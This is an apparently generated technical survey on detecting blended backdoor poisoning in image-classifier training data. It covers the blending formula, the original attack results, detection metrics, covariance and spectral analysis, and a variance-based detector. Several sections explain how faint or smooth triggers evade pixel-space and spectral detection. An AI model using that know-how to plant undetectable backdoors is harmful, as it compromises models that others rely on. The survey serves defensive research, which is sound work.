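# Detecting blended backdoor poisoning in image training data

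## Blended poisoning and what a detector has to find

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "lorry" or the name of an employee. Its developers collect a training set, a large set of pictures, usually already labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network's outputs match those labels. CIFAR-10, a standard small benchmark, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, 5,000 for each of ten classes.

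Anyone who can change a classifier's training set can influence how it behaves, and strangers can add images to many training sets. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers gather data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an attacker need only put corrupted images online and wait for a crawler to collect them. Researchers call this data poisoning. A poisoned image is one that the attacker has altered, inserted or relabelled to change what the trained model does.

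*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error rate. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular inputs chosen by the attacker. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to associate a pattern, the trigger, with a target class the attacker chooses. The model then assigns any picture with the trigger to the target class, whatever the picture shows, and labels other pictures as usual. Testing the model on ordinary pictures therefore reveals very little about a backdoor, which is a good reason to look for the poisoned images themselves, ideally before training.

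### Mixing a trigger into an image

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, commonly from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, or equivalently one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. That space is pixel space. To blend a trigger into a picture, the attacker takes a weighted average of the two lists:

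poisoned image = (1 − α) · image + α · trigger

The weight α is the blend ratio. At 0 the picture stays as it was, and at 1 the trigger replaces it.

If a pixel has the value 100 and the trigger's value at that spot is 200, blending with α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. The same trigger would darken a pixel of 240 to 232. The change is always α · (trigger − image), so one trigger changes each picture differently. No pixel can change by more than 255α, which is 51 levels of brightness at α = 0.2 and about 5 at α = 0.02.

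For a trigger that covers only part of the picture, such as a pair of glasses, the attacker adds a mask m that equals 1 where the trigger lies and 0 elsewhere:

poisoned pixel = (1 − αm) · image pixel + αm · trigger pixel

Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it, α = 1 gives an opaque sticker and a smaller α gives a translucent one.

### The original experiments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced blended poisoning in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) count it as one of the first two backdoor attacks in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. The other is BadNets, which stamps a visible patch on the picture. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no knowledge of the model, has no access to the existing training images, and can add only a small number of images.

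Their task was face recognition. From a collection of video frames they kept 1,283 people with at least 100 frames each, about 600,000 images in all. They made the poisons by blending one fixed pattern into face pictures from a separate pool and labeling them all as one randomly chosen person, the target. They trained a nine-layer network called DeepID from scratch. To test the backdoor, they blended the same pattern into the faces of the benign dataset and measured the attack success rate, which is the fraction of these faces that the network assigned to the target with a confidence above 0.85.

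They tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The blend ratio used at test time could be higher than the one used in the training data, since the attacker has to hide the trigger from whoever checks the dataset but may not need to hide it later. These are some of the results:

| Trigger | α in training | Poisoned images | α at test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
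| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 0.5 | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 0.2 | 53.74% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 0.1 | 1.83% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 0.2 | 83.00% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 0.2 | 99.89% |

The headline success rate of more than 97% from 115 poisoned images applies to the noise pattern, with a much stronger trigger at test time than in the training data. When the trigger was equally strong in both, it fooled the same model about half the time. That model's accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poison.

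The Hello Kitty rows are more worrying for detection. At α = 0.02, the poison shifts each pixel by at most about five levels out of 255, yet 577 such images produced a nearly perfect backdoor. A fainter poison can also produce a stronger backdoor. When the noise pattern was tested at a strength of 0.1, training at α = 0.1 gave higher success than training at α = 0.2 for every number of poisons tried (for example, 27.96% against 6.80% with 577 poisons). The order reversed with a strong trigger at test time and only 115 poisons.

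There is less evidence about how visible the poisons are to people. Chen and colleagues judged from example pictures that Hello Kitty at α = 0.2 looks like a watermark and that noise at the same ratio is hard to notice. Their judgment is plausible, but they report no measurements to support it.

They also made an early attempt at detection in pixel space. They computed the mean of all training images and discarded the 5% of images furthest from it. The filter removed no poisons. They tested it on two of their other attacks, one that inserts noisy copies of a single face and one that blends in glasses through a mask, but not on the whole-image blend. There is little reason to expect it to do better on that attack, because averaging an image with something else tends to bring it closer to the mean, and the filter removes only the images furthest away.

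### Two attacks that go by the same name

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) uses the same weighted average to mix two ordinary pictures, without a trigger. One is the single picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and the other is a correctly classified picture from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to it. The attacker mixes them at many values of α between 0 and 1 and adds the mixtures to the unlabelled part of a training set. During training, the wrong label can spread from one mixture to the next.

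The attack produces a chain of blends, but it is not strictly a backdoor attack. It causes one chosen picture to be misclassified, without creating a pattern that the attacker could add to other pictures to the same effect. In Cinà and colleagues' terms, this is targeted poisoning, and Carlini explicitly leaves backdoor attacks aside. The attack still belongs beside the fixed-trigger blend because both put pixel-wise mixtures into the data. A defender told that a dataset may contain "blended" poisons needs to know which kind, because the two leave different traces.

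In pixel space, blending a fixed trigger into a picture moves the picture a fraction α of the way along the straight line to the trigger. Five hundred poisons made from five hundred pictures lie on five hundred different lines, which all meet at the trigger. Each line may well contain no training image other than its poison, because the trigger itself is normally absent from the dataset, and so is the unblended original if the attacker brought it from elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues did. Every poison contains the component α · trigger, and a detector has to compare many images to find this shared component.

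The images in a chain, by contrast, all lie on one line segment between two parent images, both of which may be in the dataset. They have nothing in particular in common with other images, so a detector has to look for points that are too well aligned to have arisen by chance. A search for a pattern common to a whole class would have almost nothing to average over. Searching for aligned points, however, would find little among five hundred fixed-trigger blends.

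### What the defender has to work with

Cinà and colleagues describe defenders by which of four things they have: the training data (which may be poisoned), a separate set of clean data, control over training, and the model's parameters. Distinguishing four starting points is useful for detection in images.

In the **images-only** setting, the defender has scraped pictures but not yet labelled them. The only evidence is the pixel values, and the defender cannot sort the pictures by class. Carlini's attack takes place in this setting.

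A defender who has both the images and their labels can compare each picture with others of the same class. If the attacker has relabelled the poisoned pictures, the target class also contains pictures that don't belong there, which is another clue. Clean-label attacks remove that clue by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class.

A small set of verified clean pictures shows the defender what normal variation looks like, so they can set a threshold without guessing. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with a hundred classes. *SAGE* (2026) assumes somewhat more, that someone has verified a small set of examples as clean or poisoned. Abad and colleagues call access to clean held-out data a standard assumption in the literature. A real defender may not be able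 to get such data, because checking pictures by eye will not reveal an invisible trigger.

The defender can train a network on the suspect data and examine its internal activations (its feature space), where a learned backdoor may stand out more clearly than in the pixels. A defender who has a model may still lack other resources. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes the defender has a finished model but no images, while *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes the defender has the full dataset and controls the training but has no additional samples.

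Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed act on a finished model and 33% act during training. Defences that act before training make up less than 5%, even with multi-stage hybrids included. Tests on raw pixel values belong to this last group. They have the fewest requirements, which matters when comparing their results with those of a method that needs a trained network and thousands of clean images.

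### One percent of what?

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and the within-class share is the poisoned share of the target class. Suppose an attacker takes a total of 500 images from nine of the CIFAR-10 classes, blends a trigger into each, and relabels them all as the tenth. The poisoning rate is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The target class grows from 5,000 images to 5,500, so the within-class share is 500 out of 5,500, or about 9%. If a clean-label attacker instead alters 500 of the target class's own images, the poisoning rate is still 1%, but the within-class share is 10%.

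The gap between the poisoned share of the whole dataset and the poisoned share of the target class widens as the number of classes grows. For one clean-label attack, Yang and colleagues list a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on CIFAR-100, and both amount to 10% of the target class. In the face-recognition experiment, 115 poisons made up about 0.02% of the images. The average person in that dataset had about 470 pictures, so poisons would have made up about a fifth of the pictures under an average target's name.

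The within-class share matters more to any detector that works class by class, because it determines how far the poisons can shift the class's statistics. It also makes small classes hard to defend. *RPP* (2026) reports that on imbalanced datasets attackers succeed with fewer poisons, while existing detectors become less accurate and flag more clean images.

Benchmarks tend to use high poisoning rates. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran their tests on BackdoorBench, a common test suite, at its usual rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10 that means 5,000 poisoned images, and if the attacker relabels them all to one class, about half of that class is poisoned. Xu and colleagues found that even ten blended images, a poisoning rate of 0.02%, gave attack success rates of 11–16%, compared with 2–3% for models trained without the trigger. That is far from a reliable backdoor, but a detector that works when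 half of a class is poisoned may be useless for finding ten images.

### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Several standard figures describe how well this works:

- *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned.
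- *F1* combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low.
- *AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

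Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC don't depend on the proportion of images that are poisoned. Precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, depends on it heavily. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied to 50,000 images of which 50 are poisoned, would flag 47 or 48 of the poisoned images and about 500 of the clean ones. Its precision would be about 9%.

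Here is the same detector with more poison in the data (expected values):

| Poisoned images out of 50,000 | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 47.5 | 499.5 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 500 (1%) | 475 | 495 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,750 | 450 | 91.3% | 0.93 |

The detector is the same in all three rows, so a precision or F1 score means little without the poisoning rate. AUROC does not depend on the poisoning rate, so it can be high even when most flags are false. If the scores of clean and poisoned images follow normal distributions with equal variance, this detector's AUROC is above 0.99 in every row, including the one where more than 90% of flags are false. To reach 50% precision with 50 poisons, it would need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

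The same calculation applies to current detectors. Yang and colleagues report that their method, which relies on a trained model, finds every blended poison in CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, with a false positive rate of 1.12%. At those rates, the method flags about 550 clean images along with 500 poisoned ones, a precision of roughly 47%.

Running the detector only on the target class would raise precision from 9% to about 49%, because poison is more concentrated there, with 50 poisons among about 5,000 images. But the defender normally does not know the target class, and running the detector on each of the ten classes in turn brings back all 500 false alarms. Precision therefore improves only if something else first identifies the suspect class.

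The harm from low precision depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting them all removes 1% of the clean data, which is often tolerable. Recall then becomes the pressing concern, because with 500 poisons, 95% recall leaves 25 behind, more than the ten that had a measurable effect in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. A proper evaluation covers both data loss and missed poisons, so *SAGE* reports the amount of data discarded alongside the attack success rate. If a person reviews the flagged images instead, 547 images take a day to check, and the review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a poison on sight.

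The flags are weakest as evidence of whether an attack took place. A clean set of 50,000 images would produce about 500 flags, and the set with 50 poisons produces about 547. If the flags were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 22 in either direction, so a defender who knew the exact false positive rate for their own data could just about notice an excess of 47. But if the rate were 1.1% instead of an assumed 1%, there would be about 50 extra flags without any poisoning, enough to account for the whole difference.

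## What blending does to pixel means, variances and covariances

The simplest way to bring out the component that fixed-trigger blends share is to average over them. Suppose the clean pictures of a class have the mean image μ and the attacker blends a trigger t into pictures that vary in the same way. Then the poisoned pictures have the mean

poisoned mean = (1 − α)μ + αt = μ + α(t − μ)

so the group's mean moves a fraction α of the way from the class average to the trigger.

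Variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, behaves differently. The component αt is identical in every poisoned picture and adds no variation, while the pictures' own deviations all shrink by the factor 1 − α. Squaring gives (1 − α)². The same factor applies to the covariance of any two pixels, which is the average product of their deviations and measures how far they brighten and darken together. If Σ is the table of all variances and covariances in the clean class (its covariance matrix), then

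poisoned covariance = (1 − α)² · Σ

This shrinkage does not depend on what the trigger looks like. A grey trigger close to the class average would barely change the mean but would still reduce the differences between the poisoned pictures.

A defender normally sees the poisoned pictures mixed in with the clean ones. Write q for the within-class share and d for the difference t − μ. The whole class then has

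class mean = μ + qα · d

class covariance = [1 − q(2α − α²)] · Σ + q(1 − q)α² · ddᵀ

The first covariance term is the clean variation, slightly reduced because a share q of the pictures has lost contrast. The second term arises because the class now contains two groups with different means. The table ddᵀ has dᵢ · dⱼ in row i and column j, so a single list of numbers, d, determines all of it.

These formulas assume that the blended pictures resemble the target class. If the attacker takes them from other classes and relabels them, the poisoned mean starts from the average of those classes, and the second term reflects both the trigger and the ordinary difference between classes such as frogs and lorries.

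### One pixel, worked through

This example uses hypothetical values: one pixel with a clean mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 64, a trigger value of 255, α = 0.2, and a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images.

| | Images | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 5,000 | 120 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Poisoned images | 500 | 147 | 51.2 | 2,621 |
| Whole class | 5,500 | 122.5 | 63.4 | 4,022 |

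In the poisoned group, the mean rises by 27 and the variance falls by 36%. In the whole class, the mean rises by about 2.5 and the variance falls by 1.8%. The variance of the whole class changes so little partly because the lost contrast lowers it by 134, while the gap between the two groups' means raises it by 60.

The mean of 5,500 values with this spread has a standard error of about 0.9, so a defender who knew the true clean mean would notice a rise of 2.5. But an estimate of that mean from 30 verified clean images, the number per class that Yang and colleagues use, has a standard error of nearly 12. The class variance is even less useful for detection. If the values were normally distributed, sampling error alone would change it by about 1.9%, as much as the poison does.

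For the 500 poisons alone, the standard error of the mean is 2.3 and that of the variance is about 6%, so both changes are easy to detect. The changes are faint until the suspects are isolated, which is why Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, first use a small trained network to pick 20 suspects per class and then look for pixels with low variance.

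At α = 0.02, the blend ratio in the Hello Kitty experiments, the poisoned mean would rise by 2.7 and the variance would fall by 4%. Neither change would stand out at a single pixel, even in an isolated set of 500 poisoned images, so a detector has to combine evidence from many pixels.

### Combining pixels: principal components

A blended trigger moves all the pixels it covers in a fixed proportion, so it is natural to measure variation along one direction in pixel space. A direction is a list of 3,072 weights, scaled to length one. An image's score is the sum of its deviations from the mean, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The variance in that direction is the variance of these scores over all images.

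The first principal component is the direction in which this variance is largest. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to a total of 3,072 components. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes the components as explaining a dataset's variance in proportion to their eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the pixel variances, so dividing an eigenvalue by that sum gives its component's percentage of the total variance.

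The term q(1 − q)α² · ddᵀ adds variance along d and none at right angles to it. Suppose all 3,072 pixel values behave like the one above, which makes the trigger a blank white image, and suppose for now that clean pixels vary independently of each other. At a single pixel, the gap between the groups adds 60 to a variance of 4,096, an increase of 1.5%. Along d, the clean variance is still 4,096 because the pixels are independent, but the additions from all 3,072 values sum to about 185,000, which is 45 times as large.

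### When a trigger stands out from noise

The defender doesn't know d and has to hope that the largest components reveal it. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, can tell when they will. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, treat poisoning as a small change to the data matrix, the table whose columns are the training images. They start from a matrix X of pure noise with p pixels and n images, every entry having variance 1, and write the poisoned matrix as

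Z = X + s√(θn) · vuᵀ

Here v is the trigger's direction, s is the distance the trigger moves an image, and θ is the share of images that are poisoned. The list u has one entry per image, equal to 1/√(θn) for poisoned images and 0 for the rest, so the formula adds s · v to each poisoned column. (Granziol and Flynn write α for s, but their α is a distance, not a blend ratio.) This is a rank-one change because every column of the added table is a multiple of v.

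Even pure noise has unequal eigenvalues, since a finite sample always varies more in some directions than in others. They spread over a band whose upper edge is (1 + √(p/n))². A rank-one change produces an eigenvalue outside this band, a visible spike, only if

s²θ > √(p/n)

Granziol and Flynn do not state this condition, but it follows from a formula in their proofs. When it is not met, the largest component of the data points in an essentially random direction, even though the data is poisoned.

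For the blank white trigger, s is α times the length of d, divided by the pixel standard deviation of 64. At α = 0.2 that makes s² about 547. Subtracting the class mean before computing the covariance replaces θ by θ(1 − θ). The table compares the two sides of the condition for a class with 5,000 clean images, again as an illustration:

| α | Poisoned images | s²θ(1 − θ) | √(p/n) | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
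| 0.2 | 500 | 45 | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.2 | 50 | 5.4 | 0.78 | yes |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.78 | no |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.75 | no |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.78 | no |

In the first row, the theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 47, compared with about 3 for the top of the noise band, so the signal is easy to detect. The signal grows with the square of the blend ratio, so making the trigger ten times fainter makes the signal a hundred times weaker, and 500 poisoned images at α = 0.02 stay hidden even in this idealised setting.

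The condition concerns whether the poison is visible, not whether it does harm. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can implant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks. A single sample has no group mean or variance, but it can still stand out as an outlier if it lies far enough from the other images.

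### Why real images hide some triggers

Photographs vary more in some directions than in others, unlike white noise, which has the same variance in every direction. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation between photographs lies in a few smooth patterns, such as overall brightness or a light top half above a dark bottom half. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, report that the first 16 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components account for about 72% of its total variance.

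We can compare this with the trigger by using the average pixel variance as the unit, so that white noise would have one unit of variance in each direction. The 16 components that hold 72% of the variance average 138 units each, while the other 3,056 average less than 0.3.

*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) computes the pixel covariance over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and finds that, between the 11th and the 200th component, the eigenvalues fall in proportion to the rank raised to the power −1.35. The power law fits that range closely (R² = 0.999), though the paper cautions that slopes depend on the range chosen. At that rate, the 200th component has about a fiftieth of the variance of the 11th. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) also reports a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, but describes the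 decay as exponential.

The white overlay from the example adds 45 units of variance along the direction of overall brightness. That increase was overwhelming in white noise, but photographs already vary a lot in brightness. If that direction held a quarter of the total variance (a round number, for illustration), its variance would rise from 768 units to 788 after the attack, an increase of 2.6%. With thirty clean images, the defender could estimate the original variance only to within about 26%. The defender would see a large first component that looks like brightness, which clean photographs also produce.

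A fine checkerboard alternating between 0 and 240 would be easier to detect. At α = 0.2 it adds about 36 units, nearly as many as the white overlay, in a direction where photographs vary very little. Extending the power law beyond its fitted range gives roughly 21 units for the photographs' own 17th component and 0.7 for the 200th. The checkerboard would therefore rank near the tenth component, and anyone who displayed that component as an image would recognise the pattern.

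Even so, it would not be a spike in the earlier sense. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds that the eigenvalues of face photographs and of patches from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also decay roughly as a power law, without a clear gap between a noise band and a few outliers. A defender therefore has no cutoff for picking out the trigger and has to judge which components look unnatural. Individual pixel variances would not reveal the missing gap, because the same paper finds that they are comparable across the whole image.

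This suggests that the triggers that are hard for people to see differ from those that are hard to detect with principal components. Chen and colleagues thought their random-noise pattern was hard to notice by eye at α = 0.2, yet much of the strength of noise lies in directions in which photographs vary little. A cartoon with broad areas of flat colour is easier to see but probably harder to detect with principal components. This is an inference from the eigenvalues; Chen and colleagues did not try principal components on either pattern.

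An attacker could put a very weak trigger in the fine components. *Many Perception Tasks* reports that people cannot see these high-rank components, but networks trained on them alone still reach non-trivial accuracy. So a network can learn from variation that is tiny in absolute terms. The accuracy figures don't show whether it would learn a backdoor from a trigger too weak to disturb the covariance.

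### Curvature instead of covariance

Granziol and Flynn mainly use the rank-one model to study what a regression learns from poisoned data. They label half of the noise images +1 and half −1, then add the trigger to some of the −1 images and flip their labels. With little regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model's weights small), the average score of a new triggered image is proportional to s²θ/(1 + s²θ), so it rises linearly while poisons are few and then levels off.

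Putting the spike condition into that formula shows how far a backdoor can develop before the pixel covariance gives it away. At the threshold, s²θ equals √(p/n). For 10,000 images of 3,072 values this is 0.55, and the score has reached 36% of its ceiling. For 50,000 images it has reached 20%. More data narrows the gap without closing it. (This too is an illustration, for a linear model and white noise.)

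Granziol and Flynn therefore look for the trigger in the trained model. They use the Hessian of the loss, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the quantity that training is designed to minimise. A large eigenvalue means that the loss curves sharply in the corresponding direction. Earlier researchers had looked for signs of poisoning in the Hessian with respect to the model's weights. Granziol and Flynn compute it with respect to the input pixels instead, and give two reasons.

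Their first reason is that a Hessian describes a function well only for small steps. A small trigger is a small step in pixel space, but retraining on poisoned data can move the weights a long way, even in linear regression. When it does, there is no reason to expect the curvature around the old weights to describe the change.

The other reason involves covariance. In linear regression, the Hessian with respect to the weights is the covariance matrix of the training images, up to scaling, and doesn't depend on the labels. Granziol and Flynn argue that its largest eigenvalues come from differences between class means, and that a weak trigger in a small share of images hardly shifts those means, so they expect no new outlier eigenvalue. This is too strong as a general claim, because in white noise the blank overlay exceeds the threshold by a factor of sixty. The argument is more convincing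 for the small patches they tested, and for photographs whose own variance hides the trigger.

The Hessian of a linear regression with respect to its input is proportional to ββᵀ, where β is the vector of weights, so the weights determine it. Granziol and Flynn prove that, as the numbers of pixels and images grow together, β's component along any fixed direction becomes proportional to that direction's overlap with the trigger. The constant of proportionality increases with the poisoned share and decreases with regularisation. Their model makes this rather easy, because the clean pixels are noise with arbitrary labels, so the trigger is the only real pattern to learn.

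One experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The trigger, a cross two pixels wide, was added to the corner of 10% of the images that did not show a zero, and those images were relabelled as zeros. A simple linear classifier trained on the poisoned data had 87.75% test accuracy, compared with 88.24% without poison, and the trigger worked on 79.8% of the images that both models had classified correctly. The leading eigenvector of the input Hessian showed the cross. The second resembled the clean model's leading eigenvector, as expected if poisoning adds a spike to the ordinary structure. Subtracting the trigger's part of the first eigenvector from incoming images suppressed the attack with little loss of accuracy.

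Deeper networks gave weaker results. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, reducing the poisoned share made the trigger disappear from the largest eigenvector well before the attack stopped working. The attack depended heavily on training settings. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, it succeeded 77.24% of the time with a learning rate of 0.03 and 2.38% with 0.01. On ImageNet, the eigenvectors located the trigger even less precisely. Granziol and Flynn say that their theory does not extend to deep networks and that they considered only a signal common to all the poisons. Their image experiments compute the curvature of trained models, so the experiments do not support their claim that dataset custodians now have a spectral test for raw data before training.

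### Thresholds for detection in trained models

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, takes up the gap between success and visibility. He uses kernel ridge regression, which scores a new image by its similarity to each training image and can serve as a mathematical model of very wide networks. The similarity falls off with distance r as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. If the poisons form a tight cluster at distance r from a triggered test image, then

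curvature spike = (r²/ℓ⁴) · (change in score)²

and the spike becomes detectable when it exceeds the curvature that the clean model already has. As r shrinks, the spike vanishes but the change in score does not. Moving the triggered image from 0.2ℓ to 0.1ℓ away from the cluster, for instance, cuts the spike to about a quarter and makes the backdoor slightly stronger. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. In a linear model the factor in front does not vanish, and he finds no such built-in lag.

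The result depends on the poisoned images being almost identical in the space used to compare them. Faint blends of 500 different photographs don't meet this condition in pixel space, because at α = 0.2 they are still 80% as far apart as the originals. Granziol's argument relies on feature space, where trained networks tend to place all images with the same label close together. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average features of triggered images from the nine other classes were only 0.2 to 0.3 times as far from the target class as those of clean images.

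In his experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack success again rose before the trigger appeared in the largest eigenvector. Sometimes the trigger was in the second or third eigenvector instead, so a defender who inspects only the largest can miss a spike.

Granziol also plotted raw pixels in a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The first two principal components of the images did not separate poisoned pictures from clean pictures of the same original class, while components of the network's features did. A quick plot of the pixels can therefore miss poisoning. The result is weak evidence about pixel-space detection in general, because his main experiments used a small L-shaped mark, and the first two components are the smooth directions in which a small mark would show up least.

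## Finding a shared trigger from pixel variance and image frequencies

Aseervatham and colleagues, who isolate 20 suspects per class before looking for pixels with low variance, need no verified clean images. They assume that the attacker blends one fixed pattern, in a fixed place, into some training images and gives them the target label. If the defender knew which images were poisoned, the pattern p and its mask m would solve an optimisation problem:

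minimise (loss when clean images carry p and the target label) + λ · (size of m) + γ · (variance of the poisoned images inside m)

In other words, the pattern should fool the model, be small, and lie where the poisoned images vary little. The constants λ and γ weight the last two requirements. But the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, and solving the problem directly could yield adversarial noise, which fools the model but appears nowhere in the data. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore approximate the solution in seven stages.

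### From twenty suspects to a trigger

1. Train a network with only one or two convolutional layers on the suspect data. It is too small to recognise frogs well but can memorise a simple pattern. In each class, pick the 20 correctly classified images on which it is most confident.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, meaning how much its preference for the class changes when that pixel changes slightly. Find the pixel with the largest average gradient over the 20 suspects. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares this pixel's importance in the suspects with its importance in the images of the class that scored lowest. The class stays under suspicion if the p-value is below 0.01.
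3. Blur the gradient map and turn it into a black-and-white mask, using Otsu's method to choose the threshold automatically. Multiply the mask by a map that is bright where the suspects' pixel variance is low, and apply a threshold again. The average of the 20 suspects, seen through the resulting mask, is the candidate trigger.
4. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes. If the weak network does not assign enough of them to the suspected class, discard the candidate.
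5. Train a small detector to tell images with the trigger from images without it. The training examples come from the other classes, with the trigger blended in at random ratios between 0.1 and 1. The detector works on each image's gradient map, which gave better results than the image itself. After a few rounds it also labels the suspected class's own images and trains on those labels.
6. Apply the detectors to the whole training set and flag every image that at least one of them recognises.
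7. Train a new model, or repair the old one, using the division into clean and poisoned images.

Only stage 3, which computes the variance map and the mean image, works directly from pixel values. Stages 1, 2 and 4 need the weak network, and stages 5 and 6 also need a detector trained on that network's gradients. The defence therefore does not detect poison from pixels alone, although its networks are much smaller than the classifier the defender wants to train.

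The weak network has to learn the trigger while failing at the actual task, so the choice of network matters. Aseervatham and colleagues run the first four stages with three small networks and suspect a class if any of the networks yields a working trigger. For the later stages, they keep the network that combines low accuracy on the training data with high attack success.

Stage 2 is less strict than its 99% confidence level suggests. It compares two groups from opposite ends of the network's ranking, at a pixel chosen because it matters to one of them, so a clean class could easily fail the test. Stage 4 probably provides most of the protection against false alarms.

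### How much twenty images can show

The shrinking variance derived in the previous section gives an idea of what stage 3 has to work with. This table uses the same hypothetical pixel, with a clean mean of 120, a standard deviation of 64 and a white trigger. It assumes that all 20 suspects are poisoned and that the values are normally distributed:

| α | Fall in variance | Standard error of the variance | Rise in mean | Standard error of the mean |
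|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 32% | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 32% | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 32% | 67.5 | 7.2 |

At α = 0.5, the fall in variance and the rise in the mean are both clear. At α = 0.1, the fall is smaller than its sampling error, and the rise is about as large as its error. The recovered trigger would then be roughly half noise at each pixel, so success at low blend ratios must depend heavily on the gradient map.

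The mean image also shows a diluted trigger. At α = 0.5, the white pixel would appear as a grey of about 188, because the average still includes the underlying pictures at half strength. Aseervatham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully recover the original colours. Their example blends a white square at 50% into Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels. The recovered mask was still good enough to outline the suspicious pixels for a human reviewer.

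### Results against three other detectors

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, always with 10% of the training images poisoned. The six triggers were two grids and two squares of 3 by 3 pixels, a cartoon kitten of 10 by 14 pixels, and a larger kitten spanning the whole image. Each was tested at blend ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and as an opaque sticker. The attacker either relabelled all the poisoned images as one class or gave poisoned images from each class the label of the next class. The second attack used only the grids and squares. There were 80 configurations in all, with five repetitions of each.

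The comparison included three existing detectors. SCAn separates a trained network's activations into a part that identifies the class and a part that varies within it, then checks whether a class splits into two groups. AGPD examines how the gradients of activations are arranged. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates images that the network learns unusually well, then makes the network unlearn them. SCAn and AGPD each received ten clean images per class, while ABL and the variance-based defence received none.

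These are the average F1 scores, in percent, for blended triggers:

| Dataset and attack | α | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.1 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 68.6 |
| | 0.2 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 90.2 | 76.6 |
| | 0.5 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 90.7 | 84.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one class | 0.1 | 83.1 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| | 0.2 | 93.6 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| | 0.5 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
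| CIFAR-10, all classes | 0.1 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 14.1 |
| | 0.2 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 75.3 | 44.0 |
| | 0.5 | 91.7 | 1.4 | 84.5 | 53.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, all classes | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 8.8 |
| | 0.5 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

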